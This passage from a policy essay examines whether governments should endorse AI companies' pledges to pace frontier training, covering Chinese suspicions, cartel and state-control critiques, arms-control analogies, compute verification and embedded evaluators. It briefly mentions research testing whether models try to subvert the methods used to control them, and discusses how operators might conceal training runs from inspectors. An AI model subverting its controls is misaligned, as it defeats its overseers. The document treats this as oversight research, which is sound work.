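Amodei's September essay argued for slowing AI down, but it also gave Chinese readers much to object to. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked the U.S. government to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted Washington to crack down on chip smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres in other countries.

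The state-run newspaper Global Times responded the next day, 13 September, in an editorial quoted in The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The editorial called the essay "in essence, a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector", full of provisions to contain China. On 14 September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The same day, Trump made the opposite complaint to the editorial's, calling efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could allow China to overtake the United States.

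Amodei says openly that he wants to keep China behind, so this is not a hidden aim. His plan would be a stalking horse for American policy only if Washington were secretly behind it, and Trump's refusal to endorse it makes that unlikely. In the example above, a refusal to endorse would cut the suspicion from 0.3 to about 0.06.

For a reader who starts out more suspicious, with a prior of 0.8 and the same likelihoods, a refusal still leaves the probability at 0.36. Chinese state media probably did start with a high prior. In March 2025, well before the calls for pacing, Global Times' *US ‘China AI threat’ narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* described American chip restrictions as part of a general effort to exclude China from the world's technology. The newspaper published its editorial on Amodei on the day Trump first refused, so the refusal can hardly have influenced it.

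Chinese researchers had already made a more careful case in June, after Anthropic published a report arguing that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points to the company's close ties with the American security services. In 2025 Claude became the first frontier model the U.S. government allowed on its classified networks. According to press reports the paper cites, Anthropic also sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help it use the Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations. The company refuses to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, but the paper notes that this still permits many foreign military and intelligence uses. It concludes that a corporate call for a pause could become a tool of competition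 between states.

The same analysis contains strong evidence against the idea that Anthropic acts for the U.S. government. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to remove its two restrictions, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and labelled it a risk to the national security supply chain. Anthropic sued. In June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreigners' access to its newest models. The Fudan researchers treat the February dispute as part of Anthropic's effort to build a responsible image. But if Pentagon contracts and a lawsuit against the administration both count as signs of the same strategy, neither is good evidence that the strategy exists.

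Companies that exploit fear of China have usually pushed for faster AI development, not pacing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI, which both sell AI to the military, used the Chinese threat to argue for a larger Pentagon AI budget and won lucrative contracts. A company that only wanted to profit from the rivalry would more naturally have joined them. Amodei wants both an American lead and a slowdown, and would use the lead to make the slowdown safe.

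Beijing can reject Amodei's plan without suspecting that someone else is behind it. Under the plan, China would cooperate on the pace of AI while staying short of the chips it needs to catch up. A Chinese official who believed everything Amodei wrote about the dangers could still refuse, just as NATO governments could refuse the Rapacki Plan even if they believed Poland had written it alone. Removing the suspicion would therefore not persuade China to join unless the terms changed too.

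China has not rejected cooperation in principle. The South China Morning Post's *World does not want AI Iron Curtain, China's Communist Party mouthpiece says* reports that in June the People's Daily called on China and the United States to work together on AI governance. A month earlier, Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI between their governments.

Some Americans have the reverse suspicion, that China is behind efforts to slow AI in the United States. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* claims that Beijing "appears to be orchestrating" a campaign against American data centres through Senator Bernie Sanders. China would gain if America built fewer data centres, but that isn't evidence that it directs Sanders, who has his own reasons for opposing them. China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) reports that the investor Kevin O'Leary made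 a related claim on Fox News, that Chinese money was funding opponents of data centres in Utah. It says he then admitted he had no evidence, and the channel apologised on air. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in telling this story, but viewers could check the apology.

### Large companies and the stock market

Critics also use the idea of a stalking horse more loosely, for a company that hides commercial aims behind a concern for safety. The FTC chairman's remark about "moat-digging" is an example. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* sets out the charge at length. Its first argument, about compliance costs, is the one Sacks makes. It also argues that free, open models, including cheap Chinese ones, threaten the leading companies' business, and that rules on frontier models could hold those models back. Finally, it argues that AI companies spend enormous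 sums on training for fear that a rival will overtake them, so slowing down together would let them all cut spending without that risk.

The magazine compares the pledges to earlier cartels. During the Great Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed that trade associations coordinate whole industries with the government's help. His plan covered only firms with at least 50 employees, which the magazine calls "the 'frontier' threshold of its time". Railway companies lobbied for a law that made them publish their rates, so that each could see whether the others were secretly undercutting the agreed price. The magazine thinks embedded evaluators could likewise show AI companies whether their rivals were secretly breaking the pledge.

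The railway comparison is apt because any system that reveals whether companies are keeping a safety pledge could also reveal whether they are keeping a cartel agreement. The risk depends on what the evaluators examine and whom they tell. A cartel would gain little from public reports on whether a company monitors its agents, but much more from an evaluator who tells each company when its rivals plan to train their next models. The comparison with Swope also has some force, because a threshold exempts small companies at first but applies to a challenger just as it begins to compete with the leaders.

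The June analysis from Fudan adds a charge about the timing of Anthropic's call for an optional pause. Anthropic filed confidential papers for a stock-market listing on 1 June, a week after raising money at a valuation of $965 billion, and published the call three days later. The figures it gave to show how fast AI was advancing also showed investors how good its own models were. The analysis also finds it telling that Amodei had not signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause.

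In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) takes a more generous view of Amodei's motives. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. He expects evaluators who earn a fifth of what the employees at the next desk do to eventually apply for jobs at the company, while the money to pay them equally would probably come from its investors. The American Conservative adds that METR, which Amodei named as a possible evaluator, has received money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister.

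The blogger Alberto, who considers Amodei mostly honest, replies that a company's need for profit does not prove that its leader cares about nothing else. He adds that Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to bring it about. The American Conservative's own account supports this, reporting that Amodei asked the Senate for a system of testing and auditing in 2023, three years before the planned listing. Amodei has said of the open letter that the models of 2023 were too weak for a pause to be useful.

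A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than its early speeches. In June the Fudan researchers could fairly complain that Anthropic itself had expressed only a vague willingness to slow down. In November it postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Suppose an honest company would do this 40 per cent of the time, and one using safety as a front only 10 per cent. An outsider who thought there was a 30 per cent chance that Anthropic was using safety as a front should then lower that estimate to about 10 per cent. But a six-week delay may be a small sacrifice to impress customers and regulators before a listing. If a company using safety as a front would make it 30 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 24 per cent. A longer delay that visibly lost Anthropic customers would be stronger evidence of sincerity.

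Pacing could still harm competition, because even a sincere company can propose rules that happen to shut out its rivals. Economists call the resulting alliances "Bootleggers and Baptists," after American campaigns to ban alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and illegal sellers supported because a ban was good for business. The sellers profited even though the Baptists were sincere. Lawmakers who worry about this can change the rules, for example by having a public agency choose and pay the evaluators. Anthropic's response to such a change would also be evidence of its motives, since a company that mainly wanted friendly evaluators would resist it.

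### State control

Some people fear that a pledge prepares the way for the government to take over frontier AI. A company that says its own technology may soon be too dangerous to control gives officials a reason to take charge of that technology themselves. The Fudan researchers joke that Trump and his commerce secretary may have read Anthropic's June report closely, since the order against the company's models came eight days later.

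The order did alarm people abroad. In the China Daily article *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, Wang and Zhang (2026) call it an example of Washington's "tightening grip on frontier AI technologies". Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it took both models offline worldwide. As a result, the order also affected Americans who were still entitled to access.

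The report probably did not cause the order. Officials acted because they doubted Fable's safeguards, and their export-control powers did not depend on any pledge. Anthropic publicly objected that Fable's safeguards were better than those of any earlier model. Amodei has since asked for a law that would let the authorities block dangerous training runs, so he does want the state to have more power, but under a published law rather than through a sudden order.

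Endorsement matters more to this charge than to the one about incumbents, because here the government is both the endorser and the suspected beneficiary. An official who praises a pledge may care about safety or may want access to the companies. Evaluators who can see a training run could tell the government how to slow it down, but also which company has the best model for military use. An endorsement would be less alarming if it came with a legal limit on what officials may do with that information.

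### Self-policing instead of law

The fourth charge is that companies offer to regulate themselves, and seek the government's endorsement, to prevent a binding law. Karpf thinks self-regulation usually serves this purpose. He notes that the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison work inside banks because the law requires them and the government can impose heavy fines. Without such a law and the threat of fines, he expects embedded evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

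The White House accord fits this charge better than Anthropic's pledge. The accord calls for controls that most of the companies already had, and its signers would start with an advantage if Congress turned it into law. Amodei, by contrast, published an outline of a binding law in November, two months after signing. Karpf had written in September that Amodei wanted the government to require only what Anthropic already did, but the outline's waiting period for new models is much longer than the one Anthropic was trying out.

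The simplest forms of this charge and the one about incumbents are hard to combine. Companies that want regulation because it would shut out their rivals have no reason to ward it off. A critic can reconcile the two charges by saying that the companies want a weak law that they have written themselves, and would use pledges to prevent a stronger one. That strategy is plausible. Companies following it would support a bill based on the accord and oppose one that let a public agency stop their training, but Congress has not yet tested whether they would.

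### Reassuring one audience and alarming another

Poland needed Moscow's consent to propose its plan, but that consent was part of the reason NATO governments distrusted the plan. An American endorsement of a pledge on frontier training could similarly encourage some developers and make others suspicious. Anthropic's American rivals might take it as a sign that the government will help with antitrust law and disapprove of companies that break the pledge, but a Chinese developer might take it as a sign that the pledge is American policy.

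This could make a pledge fail, as in the following example with invented numbers. Suppose an American company has three American rivals and one Chinese one, and restraint works only if none of them races. Before any endorsement, the company thinks each American rival is 92 per cent likely to restrain itself and the Chinese one 88 per cent. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all four will do so is 0.92³ × 0.88, or about 0.69. That is just above the two-thirds the company needed in the stag hunt described earlier, so it restrains itself too. Then the president endorses the pledge. The company's confidence in each American rival rises to 98 per cent, but its confidence in the Chinese one drops to 60 per cent. The overall chance falls to about 0.56, which is below two-thirds, so the company races.

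The endorsement would do little harm abroad, and could still help at home, if no Chinese company were close to the frontier or if the Chinese developer had never been likely to join. Chinese praise for an American pledge would raise a similar suspicion in Washington, where people who already think Beijing is behind the opposition to data centres would take it as proof.

An endorsement is much more reassuring when it comes from the government that a front would harm. Suppose Beijing would endorse 30 per cent of honest American pledges but only 5 per cent of those that were fronts for Washington. For an observer who put the probability that a pledge was a front at 0.3, Beijing's endorsement would lower it to about 0.07. That would be especially useful to Chinese developers, who have the most reason to fear an American trick. But Beijing is unlikely to endorse any plan that keeps the chip restrictions,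 which Amodei considers necessary for a safe slowdown.

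## Where the comparison with arms control fails

Drawing lessons for frontier training from nuclear-weapon-free zones requires an argument by analogy. Its premises are:

1. AI companies are like the states of a region, separate parties that can agree to limit themselves.
2. Governments are like the nuclear powers, outsiders whose support the parties want but do not strictly need.
3. A pledge asks a company to give up about as much as a zone asks of a state.
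4. Inspectors can check a limit on training much as they check a ban on nuclear weapons.
5. A pledge lasts, as a treaty does.

If all of these hold, government endorsement should help a pledge in roughly the way the protocols helped the zones. It would add a useful promise from a powerful outsider but would not persuade a company to join if it had its own reasons to refuse.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. These works repeatedly mention the same differences: AI is software, it changes quickly, private companies lead its development, compliance is hard to check, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz thinks the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

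### A government is not an outsider to its own companies

No nuclear power had legal authority over the states that first brought the Latin American treaty into force, although the United States had plenty of economic influence over them. An AI company, however, is subject to its government's legal authority. The government can order it to withdraw a product, as happened to Anthropic with Fable, and can also tax it, buy from it or prosecute it.

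The 2026 White House accord shows how close a government can be to the companies whose pledges it endorses. The White House's statement on its December meeting with the signatories also addressed an unrelated matter, recent AI discoveries in cryptography. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the statement said the companies had joined officials in reiterating "the government's assessment" that these discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies would have said this unprompted.

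Even the people who check a pledge may depend on the government. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* reports that the FTC's chairman attended the lunch at the accord's signing, a day before the agency disclosed its investigation of AI companies. It also reports that the FTC plans to compel testimony from METR, which could serve as an embedded evaluator. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, have legal immunity for their official work.

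A government's power over companies makes its endorsement of their pledges harder to interpret. When France signed the South Pacific protocols, it clearly had not forced the members to adopt their treaty ten years earlier. When a company signs a text beside a president who controls its exports, it may agree with the text or be afraid to refuse, and its rivals cannot tell which. If it signed out of fear, it may keep the pledge only while the fear lasts. However, a government can follow its praise with an order, which no nuclear power could do for a nuclear-weapon-free zone.

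Nuclear-weapon-free zones are a better guide to what a foreign government's endorsement can do. Britain can test Anthropic's models and could restrict their sale there, but it cannot order a training run in the United States to stop. Britain's support for a company's pledge is therefore more like a nuclear power's support for a zone than Washington's is.

### Giving up weapons and giving up business

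Most members of nuclear-weapon-free zones had no weapons programme to give up, but a frontier AI company makes its money from the results of frontier training and would lose customers and investors if it delayed for long. Its closest counterparts among the zones' members are the long-time holdouts, Argentina and Brazil. The members' good record of compliance is therefore a poor predictor of how companies would behave.

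A narrower pledge would require companies to give up less. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, called the term "pacing" vague in August 2026 and proposed a more precise meaning. Experts would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to cause severe risks, and at what level. A company that passed such a threshold would move staff and computing power from that research to safety work or to new uses of existing models. It could keep selling its products, and AI capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

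Under this version, the companies' sacrifice would be closer to that of a typical zone member, but compliance would be harder to check because inspectors would have to distinguish permitted from restricted research done in the same building and on the same chips. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that slowing or steering AI development takes largely the same monitoring as halting it.

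### Counting uranium and counting computation

For decades, the IAEA has treated 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, which gives nuclear inspectors a stable target. Inspectors of frontier training would instead have to track computing power, algorithms and the use of AI in research, all of which change quickly.

Computing power is the easiest to count because it depends on physical chips that few factories can make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think inspectors could track new chips from the factory and monitor those in known data centres. They consider hidden data centres the weak point, because smaller ones look like ordinary buildings. The table gives their estimates, counting chips as equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip.

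| Chips | Power needed | Cooling equipment visible from outside | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have similar units |

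Satellites can find most facilities in the table's largest size category if nobody is hiding them. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Their figure for what satellites can detect is based on one analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Better algorithms make dangerous training runs harder to detect every year. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 annually. If a dangerous run needs 10,000 chips today, at the slowest rate it would need about 1,100 in two years, few enough for a hotel's cooling equipment to conceal. At the fastest rate, it would need fewer than 200 in one year.

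In a known data centre, inspectors could keep accounts much as the IAEA does. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting", in which the operator records what its chips do and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. For example, 10,000 H100s running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the operator can document 6.9 million, it has 300,000 left to explain. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, those chips could perform

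300,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 4 × 10²³ operations,

which is more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. A gap of 4 per cent in the accounts could therefore hide a sizeable training run, though one far smaller than a frontier run today.

Checking the operator's records is harder than adding them up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 study of monitoring methods, notes that inspectors cannot distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation by power use alone. Software can classify what chips are doing when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster of chips, without a processor that both sides must trust. This record would give inspectors raw evidence of how the operator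 used the chips, but they would still have to judge whether that use was allowed.

Algorithms leave fewer physical traces than weapons do. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method can reliably detect the use of so little computing power. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a company needs bigger, more visible tests before relying on them. Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify compliance with limits on research. He considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising against secret projects, and automated review of code and of AI use the most promising inside known companies.

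The use of AI in research may be the hardest to check. To confirm that Anthropic had kept to its 14-day wait, an evaluator would need to know what every internal copy of the new model was doing. Scher notes that companies already scan their models' work for prohibited uses. They could fairly easily add AI research to the list, but they would find it harder to prove to an outsider that the scan covered every copy.

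A company cannot easily undo a breach either. After South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons, inspectors could check its account by measuring the uranium. A company that trained a forbidden model could delete it, but Barnett argues the company might be unable to prove that no copy survived. The weights of the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. He therefore wants governments to prevent dangerous training runs instead of trying to contain the models afterwards.

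Some methods are nearly ready. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance:

- security features built into chips;
- devices that read the traffic between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, power use;
- protected channels for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

Governments could start using the last three with relatively little preparation, though it is unclear how well they would work against loyal accomplices. A determined cheat could probably evade the chip-based methods and attached devices until engineers have done much more work on them.

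Recent progress has been greater in testing finished models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how an outside institute, AVERI, evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The model's weights and the institute's questions entered a secure part of Google's computers in encrypted form, so neither side had to reveal them to the other. This could help an embedded evaluator test a model that a company wants to protect, but it would not reveal whether the company was secretly training another.

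Most of this research assumes that one government is trying to deceive another, which is a much harder case than a pledge among American companies. Those companies' largest data centres are known, their employees can go to court or the press, and officials can demand documents under threat of punishment. The comparison with the zones fails because the government has authority over the companies, but that authority also makes their promises easier to check, though only if officials use it. It offers little help with a Chinese developer.

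### A treaty's notice period and a company's blog post

A member of the South Pacific nuclear-free zone can leave only if another member breaks an essential part of the treaty, and must give 12 months' notice. Governments do break or abandon treaties, but a new government inherits its predecessor's obligations unless it formally ends them. A company that has pledged to limit training can announce a new policy on its website and follow it the same day.

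A change of president can also leave a pledge's status unclear. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories of the 2023 White House commitments whether they would keep them under Trump (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Only some, including Inflection, said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. This does not show that anyone broke the pledge, but companies had little evidence of what their rivals would do next.

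There is also a case for letting pledges change. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares companies' promises to act at danger thresholds to early versions of a product, which a company tests and improves. He would judge companies partly by how often they revise their promises and whether they resolve the questions they left open. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, which has since dropped such a promise, so his argument now suits his employer. The argument is still reasonable, because better algorithms can quickly make a limit obsolete. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest a panel that would lower the permitted amount of computation whenever a model reached the same performance with less.

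That kind of revision tightens a limit to keep it effective, whereas Anthropic's revision removed one. A pledge could let a company tighten its limits immediately but require, say, six months' public notice before it loosens them. Rivals would then have time to respond, as a state's rivals do when it gives notice that it is leaving a treaty.

### What still carries over

Defenders of the comparison can reply that companies don't have to be just like states to follow the same order of events, in which the parties agree first and outsiders support them afterwards. Some people in the industry want this order. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the employees' letter in July but would prefer the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily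 before the government steps in.

The reasons for that order only partly apply to companies. Companies know more about training than officials do, so they have a good case for writing the first draft of a limit. They have a much weaker case for deciding whether it is strict enough, because nobody elected them to speak for the people their models could harm, while the governments of a region at least claim to speak for the people their treaty protects.

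The need for credible authorship carries over better. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the accord's term, "super intelligence", on the day of the accord. Even if the companies wrote the rest, a foreign reader would have good reason to think the president influenced the text. A pledge on frontier training could avoid this problem if the companies published the full text before any official commented on it.

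The comparison also holds for promises that only the powerful can make, since companies cannot exempt themselves from antitrust law. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* accepts arms control as a model for setting red lines and keeping rivals in contact, but argues that governments cannot enforce a pause because AI depends on data, algorithms, chips and talent spread across the world. This argument gives too little weight to how few factories make the chips. The paper instead proposes restraints that benefit each party whatever the others do, which fairly describes what the zones were for most of their members. Companies could agree on some restraints like this, such as protecting model weights from thieves. A long delay in training would qualify only if a company feared its next model more than it feared its rivals.

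### Cartels, professions and superpowers

The 2026 position paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* relies mainly on the nuclear comparison because using several would have broken up a short argument. It concedes that no historical comparison is perfect. Other comparisons are worth trying for government endorsement of companies' pledges, because they lead to different predictions.

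If a pledge works like a cartel, government praise will not stop companies from cheating, but official inspectors will help hold the cartel together, as critics of embedded evaluators fear. In that case, companies will also accept delays that save them all money and resist limits that only make the public safer. The cartel comparison fits a joint delay better than Anthropic's, because a company in a competitive market rarely profits from holding back alone.

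A professional code is a more hopeful comparison. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met the next year at Asilomar, in California, to agree on conditions for resuming. The scientists acted first, as the states of a zone do, but in 1976 the U.S. National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that made their restraint a condition of its funding. If the comparison holds, endorsement works when officials attach a code to something that members need, such as a grant, licence or contract. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the biologists were mostly academics, who had much less to lose than AI companies do.

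Individual employees might fit the comparison with arms control better than their companies do. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI research. If many of them refused to work on a run that broke a pledge, their employer could not quickly replace them. A government could support a professional code against such work by protecting people who report violations, which would probably matter more to employees than a public ceremony with their chief executives. This source of pressure will weaken as AI systems take over more of the research.

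In a treaty between superpowers, governments make the promises and companies obey the resulting laws. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft of such a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Anyone with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Experts disagree widely on such thresholds. In the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, the threshold for a ban ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

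If the danger requires a treaty of this kind, a government does very little by merely endorsing a company's pledge. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Beijing would care less about a president's endorsement of Anthropic's restraint than about whether it could check American data centres and whether the terms would leave China permanently behind. According to one work Hatz reviewed, the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed over a similar concern, because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

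For companies in one country, the professional code is probably the best of these comparisons, because it includes a government with power over the people making the promise. Between the United States and China, the superpower treaty is the better comparison. A pledge could still help prepare for such a treaty. Baker and colleagues suggest using voluntary company commitments to try out verification methods, and the Institute for Progress wants American officials and companies to build a fully verifiable data centre for the same purpose. If a company tested methods for verifying its pledge there, Chinese experts could judge those methods for themselves, even if they distrusted the government that had endorsed the pledge.

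## The case for silence or deliberate distance

A government could avoid that distrust by leaving the pledge alone. The argument for deliberate distance has three premises:

1. A pledge works only if rivals and foreign governments believe that it is the companies' own.
2. Endorsement weakens that belief.
3. Endorsement supplies nothing that companies cannot get in another way.

If all three are true, endorsement does more harm than good, and a government that wants the pledge to succeed should not endorse it.

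The first premise is too broad. Anthropic's delay works even if no one in Beijing thinks it sincere, because the training run still starts later. American rivals deciding whether to match a conditional pledge need to know if Anthropic will keep its word, and they may not care whose idea the pledge was. They might even trust it more if they suspected the White House was behind it, since the White House can punish a company that cheats. The premise is most plausible for a foreign government deciding whether to let its own companies slow down.

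The earlier discussion of how people infer a hidden sponsor showed that the second premise is often right, but distance cannot make a company independent if it isn't. Claude runs on the U.S. government's classified networks. A Chinese official who finds this suspicious will still be suspicious if the president says nothing about Anthropic's pledge.

### What companies cannot get elsewhere

The third premise needs the most scrutiny, because companies have substitutes for much of what government endorsement offers. They can reassure one another with a joint announcement. Customers, investors and employees can punish a broken promise, and senators can threaten a law without ever having praised a pledge. Outside evaluators can check compliance if the company gives them access.

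Only a government can protect an agreed slowdown from antitrust law or stop a developer that never signed the agreement.

But a government can provide both without praising anyone. Officials can decide that an agreement does not harm competition without calling it wise, and Congress can restrict every developer's training without mentioning a pledge. The third premise is therefore true of speeches and ceremonies but false of government help in general. It is a reason for officials to stay out of writing and publicizing a pledge, but not a reason to ignore the pledge's legal problems.

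A stricter defender of government distance could answer that companies should make separate promises, which need little legal help, instead of joint agreements. That would be enough only if companies kept their promises when rivals did not match them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a promise of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous they could be and set out the safeguards each level required. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training until they were.

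The company dropped the promise in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It now commits to publishing safety goals and regular risk reports. It would consider a delay only if it had a significant lead over its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the strongest safeguards might be impossible for any single company to implement alone, and that the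 political climate in Washington had turned against the regulation it had hoped would follow.

These reasons count against relying on separate promises, but they hardly favour endorsement. A minister's praise would not have made the tests clearer or slowed a rival down. Eight months after Anthropic made its promise, it signed a similar one in Seoul that the British and South Korean governments endorsed, but this official support did not keep the original promise in place.

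In the same week, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to lift its two restrictions on how the government may use Claude. It therefore kept limits that its government openly opposed, while dropping one that no government had attacked. The most likely explanation is the difference in what it stood to lose. Anthropic lost government business by refusing the Pentagon, but during a long pause it could have lost its place among the leading developers. Official approval or disapproval seems to have mattered less than what rivals would gain.

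The delay announced in November shows that Anthropic can still restrain itself without the old promise. But it now decides case by case, which makes it harder for its rivals to predict what it will do.

### Embedded evaluators in practice

Amodei and Altman promised employee-like access for outside evaluators on 12 September, before any government had endorsed the idea. Anthropic has come much closer to providing it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this access and would publish its assessments.

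The terms had been in dispute until shortly before. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, says that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. According to one of Reuters' sources, Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations. Anthropic has since set up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the second tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they may criticise in public. METR is in the third tier, which has similar publishing rights and the widest access.

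Some evaluators are less independent than METR. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first evaluator Anthropic named, the consulting firm Accenture, is already its business partner, and that Anthropic will pay for the work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against significant commercial ties of this sort. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, though it uses access and computing credits that AI companies provide, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

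OpenAI announced its programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project to test whether models try to subvert the methods used to control them. The terms were narrower than METR's at Anthropic, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* explain.

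| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with office space and company hardware | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, much as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No access to internal messages; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with staff it has not approved |
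| Publication | No company veto; narrow redactions that METR may dispute in public | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

The other three projects are narrower still. METR will examine one large reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests and may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. As thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was a central purpose of embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't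 look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of the teams. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. This may be a sincere first step, but three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired thought it was a retreat. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

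The best evidence for deliberate distance is how OpenAI justified the programme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord. OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, according to thezvi, who thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord but not the pledge. The White House endorsed the weaker text, which gave OpenAI an official standard it could meet without keeping Altman's pledge.

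However, Anthropic signed the same accord, cited it in its announcement and still gave METR far more access than OpenAI did. OpenAI also had its own reasons to limit access. thezvi notes that even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide and finds evaluators expensive and annoying. The accord probably made it easier for OpenAI to offer less, but nobody can show that OpenAI would have offered more without it.

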